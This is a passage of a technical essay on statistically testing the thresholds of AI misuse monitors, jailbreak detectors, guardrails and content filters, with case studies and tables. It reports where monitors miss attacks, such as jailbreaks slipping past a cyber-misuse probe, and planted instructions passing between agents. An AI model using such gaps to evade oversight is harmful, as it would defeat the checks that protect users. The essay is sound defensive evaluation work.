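The correction is needed even when agreement with people is high. In Arawjo's tests of ratings on a five-point scale, uncorrected comparisons produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range many researchers would call almost perfect. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the false findings but didn't eliminate them.

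Asking the model ten times about each conversation also doesn't produce ten independent labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the design effect to measure how much information repeated verdicts on the same item add. It calculates the effect separately for items whose correct label is yes and items whose correct label is no, because pooling them would make an accurate model's verdicts seem highly correlated simply because they were accurate.

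### Choosing the threshold on the same data

The random error of a threshold set at a fixed rank among the benign scores, such as the eighth highest of 100, is easy to calculate. Trying several thresholds and keeping one whose bound looks good is a bigger risk because, as with searching many groups, each extra try is another chance to pass by luck. Thresholds tested on the same conversations share many flags, so the chance of passing by luck grows more slowly than with independent tests, but it can still be well above 5%.

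Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, seem to underestimate this problem. Their system decides when a simple model can replace an expensive one. It computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound at each possible threshold, from the lowest up, and keeps the first threshold that passes. They argue that this needs no correction because the order is fixed in advance. But fixed-sequence testing, the rule they cite, requires the search to stop at the first failure, and their search continues past failures until a threshold passes.

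A firm that wants to limit false positives can start at the highest threshold, lower it in steps planned in advance, and stop as soon as the upper bound exceeds the allowed level. It can then safely use the last threshold that passed. Alternatively, it can choose the threshold on one half of the data and compute the bound on the other half. This permits any kind of search but leaves fewer items for choosing the threshold and computing the bound.

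Collecting data until the result looks good causes a similar problem. Suppose the true false positive rate is exactly 5%. The firm labels 59 benign conversations and stops if there are no flags. Otherwise it continues to 93 and stops if there is only one flag, then to 124 and stops if there are only two. Each of these limits comes from the table above and would be valid alone. Using all three raises the chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 5% from 4.8% to 9.3%.

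### Recall from few harmful examples

Only harmful items count towards recall, and most operators have few of them. Anglin calculates that estimating a recall of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 145 harmful items, and a recall of 80% takes about 245. If 1% of security conversations are harmful, the firm would have to label about 14,500 random conversations to find 145. Using data from other groups can reduce the number needed, but only by assuming that the groups are similar.

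Developers therefore often write harmful examples themselves or generate them with a language model. The interval then describes the monitor's recall on attacks produced the same way, and real attacks may differ. Synthetic examples also tend to come from a few templates, in which case the design effect applies to them too.

Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is unsurprising, since most real users aren't attempting attacks, and it doesn't show that the prompts differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

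The firm should at least report recall separately for real and synthetic conversations. Suppose 15 of its 20 harmful conversations were synthetic, and the monitor caught 13 of those but only 2 of the 5 real ones. The combined recall is still 75%. The exact interval is 60% to 98% for the synthetic conversations but 5% to 85% for the real ones, so the firm would know very little about the monitor's recall on the cases it cares about most.

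### Over-sampling flagged conversations

Live traffic can provide real harmful examples, and the monitor's flags are a good place to look for them. But flagged conversations include only the attacks the monitor caught, so estimating recall also requires a sample of unflagged conversations.

Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, worked out how to combine the two samples for classifiers that sort Yahoo Mail. Suppose the firm's monitor has flagged 900 of 10,000 security conversations. Reviewers label a random 300 of the flagged conversations and find 50 harmful ones. They also label a random 910 of the 9,100 unflagged conversations and find 5. Scaling each sample back up gives

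caught = 900 × 50/300 = 150

missed = 9,100 × 5/910 = 50

recall = 150 / (150 + 50) = 75%

Without the scaling, recall would appear to be 50/55, or 91%, because the reviewers looked at a third of the flagged conversations but only a tenth of the others.

To get an interval, Shang and colleagues work with the ratio of missed to caught, here 50/150. They multiply and divide it by

exp(1.96 × √((1 − a)/50 + (1 − b)/5))

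where a and b are the harmful shares of the flagged and unflagged samples. The factor comes to about 2.48, which gives a recall between 55% and 88%. The formula is approximate and needs at least five or ten items in each category, so this example barely qualifies.

About 92% of the variance comes from the five missed attacks, so labelling more flagged conversations would hardly improve the estimate. A simple random sample of 1,210 conversations would have measured recall about as well. Over-sampling flagged conversations always improves the estimate of precision, but it improves the estimate of recall only up to a point, then makes it worse. In this example, that point is about 1.7 times the flagged conversations' natural share.

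The benefit is larger when flags are rare and mostly wrong. For a monitor that flags about 1% of traffic, has 10% precision, and misses half of all attacks, the best ratio is about 9.5. Over-sampling at that ratio reduces the variance of the recall estimate by 38% compared with a random sample of the same size.

If the reviewers had found no harmful conversations among the 910 unflagged ones, the estimated recall would have been 100%. But the zero-event bound for 910 items is 0.33%, which allows for about 30 missed attacks among the 9,100. Even if exactly 150 attacks were caught, recall could be as low as 83%.

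## Testing a pooled threshold on misuse detectors

Before choosing a new threshold, the security firm should check whether the developer's threshold works on the firm's own traffic. A new threshold requires labelled data and has its own random error, so there is no point in replacing one that works.

### How to test a frozen threshold

1. Freeze the threshold and everything that affects the scores, such as the model version, the monitor's prompt and the rule for combining message scores into a session score.
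2. Collect benign and harmful items from the operating population, leaving out any that someone used to train the monitor or choose the threshold.
3. Run the monitor, count the flags in each set, and compute an interval for the false positive rate and another for recall.
4. Compare the first interval with the false positive budget and the second with the lowest recall the firm would accept.
5. Plot the benign and harmful scores and see where they lie relative to the threshold.

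The old threshold passes the false positive part of the test if the whole interval for the false positive rate is below the budget, and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the interval contains the budget, the sample is too small to tell. In the invented example, 8 flags in 100 benign security conversations gave an interval of 3.5% to 15.2%, so the threshold fails a 1% budget. The recall interval of 51% to 91% is too wide to show whether the monitor meets a target of, say, 80%.

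With two-sided 95% intervals, the true false positive rate exceeds its upper bound in at most 2.5% of samples, and true recall is below its lower bound in at most 2.5%. Both bounds therefore hold in at least 95% of samples.

Showing that a threshold fails takes much less data than showing that it passes. If the true false positive rate were 1%, a sample of 35 benign conversations would contain two or more flags slightly less than 5% of the time, so two flags in 35 are already fair evidence that the rate is higher. A monitor with a true rate of 8% would produce at least two about 78% of the time. Passing a 1% budget takes at least 299 conversations with no flags. A firm that expects the threshold to fail can start with a small batch, as long as it plans any later batches in advance.

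Published error rates are sometimes calculated without counting flags. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, rechecked 21 published configurations of a text classifier whose software had interpolated between points on the ROC curve instead of applying the threshold. For one configuration, the published false positive rate was 50.0%, but applying the threshold directly flagged 23 of 1,500 benign items, or 1.5%.

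The firm should also note the false positive rate on the original calibration set, which can be well below the budget. Alfano and colleagues tested a language model monitor that gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and set its threshold for a 1% budget. It flagged only 23 of 3,846 benign sessions, or 0.6%, because many sessions tied and the next lower threshold would have exceeded the budget. If that monitor flagged 0.9% of benign sessions in a new population, it would still be within budget, but its false positive rate would have risen by half.

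The plot from the last step helps the firm decide what to do next. If the flagged benign items score just above the threshold and the harmful ones far above it, a slightly higher threshold will solve the problem. If benign and harmful items get the same scores, no threshold can separate them. A threshold can also pass the test with many benign items scoring just below it, and a small change in traffic could then put enough benign items above it to exceed the budget.

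### Reflection AI's cyber misuse probe

Alfano and colleagues work at Reflection AI, which makes the language model Beam. Their November 2026 probe uses Beam's activations to score every token (a word or part of a word) in the context of the earlier conversation. They evaluate it on traces, full records of agent sessions. The probe flags a trace if any user request or model reply crosses the relevant threshold.

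They set the thresholds so that the probe flagged at most 5% of 3,846 benign validation traces. They then ran the probe unchanged on 3,454 benign and 2,828 harmful test traces from four sources. One source was a synthetic campaign, in which an automated attacker interacted with an AI agent to produce both harmful and harmless sessions. The others were deployment data and two vendors. Handshake supplied mostly short conversations about security, and Gray Swan supplied agent sessions.

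The paper gives each rate with one standard error, such as 5.44 ± 0.52 for the overall false positive rate. A 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide, or 5.44 ± 1.02. The table shows 95% intervals for all the rates, and the numbers of benign traces are calculated from the published percentages.

| Source | Benign traces | Benign traces flagged | Harmful traces caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 1,413 | 2.48% (1.1% to 3.9%) | 97.8% (96.6% to 99.0%) |
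| Deployment data | 1,818 | 6.93% (5.8% to 8.1%) | 92.5% (91.1% to 93.9%) |
| Handshake | 166 | 9.64% (5.2% to 14.1%) | 98.1% (96.5% to 99.7%) |
| Gray Swan | 57 | 19.30% (2.5% to 36.1%) | 89.8% (82.7% to 96.9%) |
| All | 3,454 | 5.44% (4.4% to 6.5%) | 94.1% (92.9% to 95.3%) |

The overall rate is consistent with the 5% budget, but the threshold is well within budget only on synthetic traces, and it is over budget on deployment data and Handshake's conversations. The overall rate stayed near 5% because the validation and test sets had almost the same mix of sources, with about 34% synthetic traces and 52% deployment data in each. Without the synthetic traces, the overall rate would have been 7.5%. A company that installs such a probe will use it to monitor real users, so the 6.93% on deployment data is probably a better guide.

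The rate for Gray Swan is the highest and the least certain. The probe flagged 11 of 57 benign traces. If these were independent, the standard error would be about 5.2 points, but Alfano and colleagues resampled related traces together and got 8.57. That implies a design effect of about 2.7, so the 57 traces carry about as much information as 21 independent ones. The 8.57 in 19.30 ± 8.57 is one standard error, and reading the range as a 95% interval would make the evidence against the threshold look much stronger than it is.

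The interval in the table includes 5%, but simple plus-or-minus intervals are unreliable for samples this small. A Wilson interval with an effective sample size of 21 runs from about 8% to 40%, which excludes 5%. The threshold probably fails on this source, but an operator with similar traffic would need a larger sample to estimate by how much.

False positives are higher and recall is lower on deployment data than on synthetic traces, so moving the threshold can't fix both. Alfano and colleagues also report results for a stricter setting with a 1% budget, which show how much recall falls when the threshold is raised. On deployment data, the stricter setting reduces false positives from 6.93% to 1.32% and recall from 92.5% to 72.7%. On Handshake's conversations, false positives fall from 9.64% to 3.61%, but recall falls only from 98.1% to 93.2%. An operator with a 5% budget and traffic like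 Handshake's could probably use the stricter setting and lose little recall. With traffic like the deployment data, the operator would want a threshold between the two settings.

Better training data can help when a new threshold can't. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of the probe on synthetic traces alone and another on a similar amount of data from all the sources. They compared the two using a form of AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%. Mixed training raised the score on deployment and vendor data from 0.698 to 0.836 and lowered it on synthetic traces by 0.007.

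### The same probe on outside data

Alfano and colleagues also applied the frozen thresholds to 3,217 benign sessions in which real users worked with coding agents. The probe flagged 0.56% of them, with an interval of 0.3% to 0.8%. An operator who tested the probe only on ordinary coding would conclude that it was well under its 5% budget, even though it exceeds that budget on the deployment data.

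On isolated requests about cybersecurity, the probe flagged 5.73% of 750 benign requests, a false positive rate consistent with the budget. But its recall fell to 78.7% on 1,000 harmful requests, from 94.7% in the main test. An operator that tested only benign requests would have missed the drop in recall.

A detector with high recall can also still let some attacks through when attackers can keep trying. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan had got past Beam's own safeguards 1,282 times, and the probe flagged 1,195 of those attacks, or 93%. The attacker had targeted 88 kinds of forbidden behaviour and succeeded at least once on 77. On 16 of those 77, at least one successful attack also got past the probe. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so an attacker that could adapt to it might do better.

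### What the standard errors leave out

Alfano and colleagues computed their standard errors by resampling the test data while keeping the probe, its thresholds and the labels fixed. They note that this leaves out uncertainty from training and calibration, and any relation between coding sessions from the same software project.

An operator that wants to know whether this particular threshold is over budget can ignore the uncertainty from calibration, because this is the threshold it will use. That uncertainty matters to someone who wants to know whether the change of population is to blame, since the threshold may have been slightly off from the start. Setting a 5% threshold from 3,846 independent traces adds a standard error of only about 0.35 of a percentage point, too little to explain the rate on deployment data. With 200 traces, the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

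Wrong labels are harder to rule out. A language model labelled every passage in the traces, using the same procedure for training and test data. In harmful traces, the probe flagged 21% of the passages labelled benign, compared with 0.8% in wholly benign traces. Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged passages from harmful traces, and many seemed harmful despite their benign labels.

If the labelling model made the same mistake in supposedly benign traces, the true false positive rates are lower than the published ones. But the probe was also trained on this model's labels, so if it reproduces any of the model's mistakes, the evaluation counts them as correct. The standard errors don't account for either problem, and only a second check of the labels by people or a different model would show how large the two problems are.

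### Jailbreak detectors on real users' prompts

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether jailbreak detectors calibrated on curated benign prompts stay within their false-positive budget on real ones. They ran five detectors on each of four open language models, making 20 combinations. Four of the detectors read the model's internal signals, and the fifth, a simpler one, looks for unusual text.

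For each combination, they used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set the threshold for a 5% false positive budget. They then measured the false positive rate on 500 prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, both collected from real users. The rate was above 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations on each dataset.

The MTK detector compares a language model's internal representation of a prompt with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them benign and half malicious. With Llama-2, its false positive rate on other Dolly prompts was close to 5%. On ToxicChat, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Tehabsim and colleagues then set new thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on the other 500.

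| Language model | False positive rate, Dolly threshold | False positive rate, ToxicChat threshold | Mean recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% |

A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, so some of the excess could be luck. To check this, Tehabsim and colleagues assumed exchangeability, meaning that reordering the combined calibration and real prompts would not change their joint distribution. Under that assumption, a realised rate above about 9% would occur only 5% of the time. Most combinations had rates above 9%, even after a correction for the number of comparisons.

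They also calibrated MTK on sets of ToxicChat prompts as small as the Dolly set. The false positive rates were lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the small sample was not the main cause of the excess false positives. A few disguised attacks in the real traffic didn't seem to explain the excess either, because removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

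A simpler explanation is that Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low for real traffic. They may have scored lower partly because 300 of MTK's 800 benign reference prompts also came from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues removed exact overlaps, but the calibration prompts still resembled the benign text the detector used as a reference. An operator should be wary of calibrating a monitor on data from the same source as its training data.

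Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, although the match wasn't exact. Real traffic from a similar service may therefore be a reasonable substitute when an operator has none of its own. But ToxicChat and WildChat are both collections of chatbot prompts, and neither represents the traffic of a security firm or a coding tool.

### How recalibration changed recall

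The new thresholds brought MTK's false positive rate close to the budget, but MTK then missed many more attacks. Its recall, averaged over twelve jailbreak families, fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The recall of a linear probe tested the same way fell from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. The detectors had reached their original recall only by flagging far more real users than the budget allowed.

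A detector could also stay within the budget and still miss most attacks. HiddenDetect on Mistral, with its original threshold, flagged only 2.6% of ToxicChat prompts. It was the only combination of detector and model within budget on ToxicChat, but it caught an average of just 3.7% of attacks.

The averages also hide large differences between families. On Llama-2, the recalibrated MTK caught 11.4% of a family labelled SAA, at a false positive rate of 5.4%. A slightly lower threshold would have caught the whole family at a false positive rate of 7.6%, because the SAA scores lie in a narrow band just below the threshold. A plot of the scores would have shown this. An operator might well accept about two more percentage points of false positives for that improvement, but would need to confirm it on fresh data.

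The 500 SAA prompts were variations on a single harmful request, so they were far from independent. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built another 850 SAA prompts, each with a different request. Recall on Llama-2 was 11.2%, almost the same as before, so the low recall was not specific to one request.

MTK's results also depend on its reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only those prompts, kept the test prompts fixed and recalibrated each time, recall for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. An operator that updates such a detector's reference data has to repeat the test, even if the code is unchanged.

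All these attacks were already public, and nobody had adapted them to the detectors, so recall may be lower against an attacker who knows which detector is in use. The team adapted some of the detectors itself for models that the original software didn't support, so the study is better evidence about thresholds than about which detector is best.

### A text-similarity guardrail

A recalibrated threshold can fail when the calibration data are too narrow. Xiao tested DonkeyRail, a guardrail that compares an AI agent's reply with the records the agent has just read and flags replies that overlap too much. The overlap may mean the agent is passing on a malicious instruction hidden in a record. But users also ask agents to quote documents and reuse templates, which produces just as much overlap.

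At its default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies written by the language model GPT-6 Luna and 98 of 192 written by GPT-6.1 Sol. Xiao then used another 192 legitimate replies from each model to set a stricter threshold, just above the fourth-highest score. At most three of those replies could trigger an alert under this rule, and because the top scores were tied, none did for either model.

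On the original test replies, which used different request templates and record formats, the stricter threshold still produced 15 false alerts for Luna (7.81%) and 69 for Sol (35.94%). Luna had also written 19 replies that carried a planted instruction to two further agents, both of which obeyed it. DonkeyRail caught 11 of these attacks at the default threshold but only one at the stricter threshold.

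The 192 replies, none of which raised an alert, came from only 24 request templates, with eight records each. If the replies had been independent and the threshold fixed in advance, the 95% upper bound would have been about 1.5%. But if every reply to a given template got the same result, there would be only 24 independent observations, and the bound would be 11.7%. The 7.81% for Luna would then be unsurprising, though the 35.94% for Sol would still be hard to explain by chance.

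Xiao changed the templates and the record formats together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. In an earlier version, where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the calibrated threshold produced no false alerts in the test either. An operator who splits one narrow dataset at random can get the same reassuring result, because both halves contain the same kinds of requests.

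Judging by the scores, probably no threshold would work well for this mix of tasks. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged all 48 of Sol's quotations and all 48 replies that reused a template, but none of Sol's 48 ordinary acknowledgements. The AUROC for separating Luna's 19 successful attacks from its legitimate test replies was only 0.64. An operator whose staff rarely ask for quotations might get few false alerts, but one whose staff often ask for them would need a different kind of monitor.

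### Very long prompts

Tests of the Gemini probes show that the same change in population can cause opposite errors in different monitors. Kramár and colleagues ran the probes on benign coding prompts padded with code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The probe they selected flagged 1.23% of these prompts, not far above its 0.7% rate on short ones.

Another probe, which builds its score from the highest-scoring tokens, flagged 1.12% of short benign prompts but 82.14% of long ones. Every extra token is another chance of a high score, so a threshold that suits short prompts can be far too low for long ones.

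A simpler probe averages its scores over all tokens. It flagged only 0.5% of the long benign prompts but missed 99.13% of attacks hidden in long prompts, compared with 13.69% of short attacks. A short harmful request hardly changes an average over 900,000 tokens. If tested only on benign data, the averaging probe would have looked better than the selected one.

The selected probe's higher flag rates on security work come from much smaller samples, with 10 flags in 149 short prompts and 7 in 61 longer conversations. The Wilson intervals are 3.7% to 11.9% for the short prompts and 5.7% to 21.8% for the longer conversations. Both are clearly above the rate on ordinary prompts, but the data can't show whether longer security conversations are flagged more often than short security prompts. The probe also caught only about 74% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 91% of short attacks.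 These are all test-set figures, so the alert rate on live Gemini traffic could differ.

### Production traffic without labels

Live traffic provides far more data than a test set, but it is usually unlabeled. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% flag rate mentioned earlier by running their final system on Anthropic's production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Two of their earlier systems, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries.

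A public dataset can therefore also contain more difficult conversations than an operator's own traffic. In that case, the threshold will be higher than the budget requires, and the operator can consider lowering it to catch more attacks.

Flag rates like these include correct flags as well as false ones. The share of all traffic that a monitor flags is an average of its false positive rate and its recall, weighted by the shares of benign and harmful items. If recall is at least as high as the false positive rate, the false positive rate can't exceed the overall flag rate.

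The 0.05% is a pooled rate, so the rate could be as high as 5% in a group that accounts for 1% of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, tested alone, flagged benign scientific requests more often than another classifier did, but they don't publish rates for separate groups of users.

The security firm can apply the same reasoning to its own staff by running the monitor silently for a few weeks and measuring the share of conversations it flags. If the upper bound on that share is below the false positive budget, the old threshold passes the false positive part of the test without any labelling. If the bound is above the budget, reviewers can label the flagged conversations to see how many were false alarms. Either way, the firm would still need harmful examples to measure recall.

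## Testing a pooled threshold on content filters and AI-text detectors

Content filters flag toxic or unsafe text, and AI-text detectors flag text that a language model probably wrote. Both often use a single threshold for everyone, typically 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their users vary more than the staff of one security firm, because they write in many languages, about many subjects and at very different lengths.

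### Why harmless text scores higher in some groups

A single threshold flags more benign text from some groups because their benign scores are higher. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 1% of them. In a group whose benign scores are one standard deviation higher, the same threshold flags about 9%, or nine times as many. If the threshold had flagged 10% to begin with, the same shift would raise that to about 39%, or four times as many. A shift can therefore multiply the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the intended rate is lower.

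Scores can rise because a classifier reacts to words that are common in harmful text. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, on benign prompts containing words typical of prompt-injection attacks. Granite Guardian flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one such word, 6 of 113 with two, and 12 of 113 with three. The counts are small, but a rise from 2 to 12 is unlikely to be chance. People who work on such attacks would use these words often. Two other guards flagged none of the 339 prompts, so the problem is avoidable.

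A whole script can have the same effect. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight prompt filter from Astroware AI. In an early design, the developers translated only the harmful training prompts into other languages. The filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then added translations of benign prompts, in 46 languages.

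### Over-flagging by language

That reduced the problem but did not remove it. The released filter comes in two sizes, 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, and its developers published these rates for each language group.

| Language group | FPR, 0.8B | Recall, 0.8B | FPR, 4B | Recall, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 99.7% | 16.1% | 99.7% |
| Other European and Semitic | 16.2% | 99.0% | 12.7% | 98.7% |
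| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 98.6% | 17.6% | 98.1% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 97.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 91.3% | 52.6% | 88.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 94.2% | 60.7% | 90.7% |

On this test, the English false positive rate was 22.1%, almost the same as for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The developers instead compare the smaller model's rates with an English rate of 4.3% from seven other benchmarks, and conclude that even the better-served languages have about four to five times as many false positives. Nearly all of that apparent language effect came from changing the test. A fair comparison between groups needs the same kind of prompts in each.

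The rates for the Indic and Southeast Asian groups remain high even on the same test, but each may describe only one language. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives an average false positive rate of 23.9% for the smaller model, while a simple average of the six rows is 35.8%. The published averages for both models match if each of the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark of mostly translated prompts, counts equally. The benchmark's only Indic language is Hindi, and its only Southeast Asian language is Thai. If the table is based on this benchmark, an operator with Bengali or Vietnamese users has no measured rate for them.

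Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. PolyGuardPrompts has about 29,000 items, or about 1,700 per language. If half of those are benign, the 95% interval around 68.5% extends only about three percentage points each way.

A higher threshold for Hindi and Thai would reduce false positives, but the filter still wouldn't work as well as it does in English, because recall in these groups is already lower and would fall further. *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't report how far recall would fall if the Indic false positive rate came down to the English rate of 22.1%.

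The developers blame limited training data and say that these two groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples. But in their own breakdown, harmful examples make up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with only 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the filter does much better. They also recommend adding more benign examples that resemble harmful ones, although Indic languages already have the largest share of those. The cause is still unclear, so the recommended data may not fix the problem.

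Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *BABELSAFE* that translated tests are also limited because translation often loses local expressions and cultural meanings that determine whether a text is harmful. They generated test items directly in each language, using rules extracted from regional AI regulations. Their 13 language settings don't include Hindi or Thai, so their results don't show what happens in those languages. Human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average, so the labelling errors discussed earlier could also occur here.

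### Identity groups and flag rates

Moderation services have a similar problem with text that mentions particular groups of people. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) audited four commercial services at a threshold of 0.5: OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective, Google Cloud Natural Language and Clarifai. Most of the test comments came from a public toxicity dataset with labels for gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation, from which they kept only comments that mentioned a single identity. They added 1,147 political comments from Reddit.

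OpenAI's service had the largest differences in flag rate between groups, and Google's had the smallest. For all four services, the differences were largest between groups defined by sexual orientation. Raising the threshold to 0.7 made some differences smaller and others larger.

A difference in flag rates doesn't establish a difference in false positive rates, however. Suppose a filter has a 5% false positive rate and 90% recall for comments about each of two groups, but 10% of the comments about the first group are harmful and 30% of those about the second. The filter will flag 13.5% of the comments about the first group and 30.5% of those about the second, even though its error rates are the same for both. Achara and Chhabra partly allow for this by also comparing comments with a similar tone towards the group they mention. But a comment can be negative without being harmful, so this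 doesn't isolate benign comments.

A small difference between groups can also be misleading, because a service that flagged everything would show no difference. Google's service flagged a larger share of comments than the others did, partly because some of its 16 categories have little to do with safety.

The audit also found that wording affects which comments are flagged. Achara and Chhabra asked a language model to paraphrase the comments while keeping their meaning. OpenAI's service then flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had originally flagged. Some paraphrases were milder, but when the researchers checked paraphrases of 100 harmful Reddit comments by hand, only 16 were harmless. If rephrasing alone can move so many comments across the threshold, a dialect plausibly could too, so an operator whose users write in a dialect should test it separately.

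### False positives by subject

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, directly measured the false positive rates of general-purpose language models used as content filters on seven safety benchmarks. Each benchmark contributed about 200 items, roughly half of them benign, and the models had to either flag each item or leave it alone. The table gives the false positive rates of three models on four of the benchmarks.

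| Benign items | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (ToxiChat) | 7% | 4% | 27% |
| Prompts that look harmful (XSTest) | 34% | 21% | 36% |
| Questions with answers (BeaverTails) | 36% | 30% | 22% |
| Statements about social groups (ToxiGen) | 33% | 12% | 61% |

With about 100 benign items per cell, each rate is uncertain by up to ten points, but many of the differences are much larger. In one statement that Mistral flagged, someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing.

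Different models also have difficulty with different material. Of the seven benchmarks, BeaverTails produced the highest false positive rates for Gemma and Qwen but the lowest for Mistral. An operator who replaces one filter with another therefore can't assume that the same groups will have too many false alarms.

OLMo-2-7B had the lowest false positive rate on ToxiGen, flagging 1% of the benign statements, but it missed 72% of the toxic ones.

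Even the format of the question can change the error rates. On a benchmark of everyday moral judgements, Gemma's false positive rate fell from 26% to 4% and its recall from 94% to 54% when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". An operator should therefore also freeze the prompt before testing a threshold.

### Text length

Longer text can raise or lower a classifier's error rates, depending on how the classifier works. Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues (2025) found in *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* that AI-text detectors with a threshold of 0.5 flagged short human-written texts (at most 1,000 characters) more often than long ones.

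A filter that splits text into pieces can wrongly flag long inputs more often than short ones, for the same reason that a long session is more likely to be flagged than a single message. *HaloGuard 1.0* divides long inputs into overlapping windows and flags the whole input if any window looks unsafe. A 10,000-token input takes about four windows of 4,096 tokens. If each benign window had an independent 4.3% chance of being flagged, the filter would flag about 16% of benign inputs of that length. The actual rate is probably lower because the windows share text.

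Length also affects recall. When Lek and colleagues surrounded a harmful passage with harmless filler, several guards became much less accurate if the passage came early in a long prompt. An operator with long inputs should therefore test a guard on harmful passages in different positions, as well as on long benign texts.

### Group thresholds for AI-text detectors

Jung and colleagues tried to reduce such differences by giving each group of texts its own threshold. They sorted texts by length (three classes), the author's apparent personality (five), formality (two) and positive or negative sentiment (two), which makes 60 groups. Length is easy to measure, but the personality and sentiment labels come from other classifiers, whose mistakes put texts in the wrong group.

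Their method, FairOPT, starts every group at the same threshold, such as 0.5. It then repeatedly tries a slightly higher and a slightly lower threshold for each group and moves towards whichever gives the higher accuracy, after subtracting a penalty if the group's F1 score falls below a minimum. FairOPT stops when the thresholds have settled, every group meets the minimum standards and the largest difference between groups is small enough, for example 0.2. The difference is only a stopping condition, so the adjustments aren't chosen to reduce it.

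The team learned the thresholds from one detector's scores on 19,117 texts and tested the method with nine detectors on another 4,779. Humans wrote about half of the texts. For each of five measures, the team calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest values.

| Gap between groups | Threshold of 0.5 | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts flagged | 0.973 | 0.677 |
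| False positive rate | 0.947 | 0.431 |
| Larger of the false positive and recall gaps | 0.850 | 0.638 |
| Precision | 0.913 | 0.733 |
| Average of false positive and miss rates | 0.751 | 0.585 |
| Mean of the five gaps | 0.887 | 0.613 |

Jung and colleagues describe this as a 27.4% reduction in disparity, but it is a reduction of 27.4 percentage points, or about 31% of the original gap. They report a loss of accuracy of less than 0.1%, but in their results it falls from 63.76% to 63.41%, or 0.35 percentage points. Either loss is small, though guessing would achieve about 50% on these data. The remaining gaps are far above 0.2.

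At a threshold of 0.5, the published false positive gap is 0.947, but the published value for the larger of the false positive and recall gaps is 0.850. The larger of the two can't be smaller than the false positive gap, so at least one of these values must come from a different calculation than the one described.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from having separate thresholds. In a version with 15 groups, the learned thresholds all lay between 0.970 and 0.998, while the two single thresholds used for comparison were 0.5 and 0.287. FairOPT made the threshold much higher for everyone, which can shrink the false positive gap simply because the detector flags fewer human texts in every group. A single threshold of about 0.98 would have been a more informative comparison. If it did nearly as well, an operator wouldn't need to identify groups at all.

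The study estimates error rates within groups but gives no confidence intervals, so it doesn't bound them. With 60 groups, an average group has about 80 test texts, or 40 human-written ones. Two false positives among 40 would give an exact 95% interval of about 0.6% to 17%. Gaps between the highest and lowest groups are even less reliable. If the true false positive rate were 5% in every group and each had 40 human-written texts, the observed gap would be at least 12.5 points in about 95% of tests. The published gaps are much larger, but groups vary in size, and very small ones can easily have observed rates near 0% or 100%.

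An operator that wants group thresholds would do better to start with a few groups it can identify reliably, such as the three length classes. If those classes were equal in size, the 4,779 test texts would include about 800 human-written texts per class, enough to put a useful bound on each class's false positive rate.

### Stated probabilities and real error rates

Many guards output a probability that a text is harmful. An operator can set a threshold directly from that number only if the probabilities are accurate on the operator's own traffic. If they are, an operator who flags everything above 0.9 can expect at most a tenth of the flags to be wrong.

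Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and average the differences. An error of 0.20 means confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average. Lek and colleagues measured it for 13 guard models on seven benchmarks. These are the results for five of them.

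| Guard | Lowest error | Highest error | Benchmark with the highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
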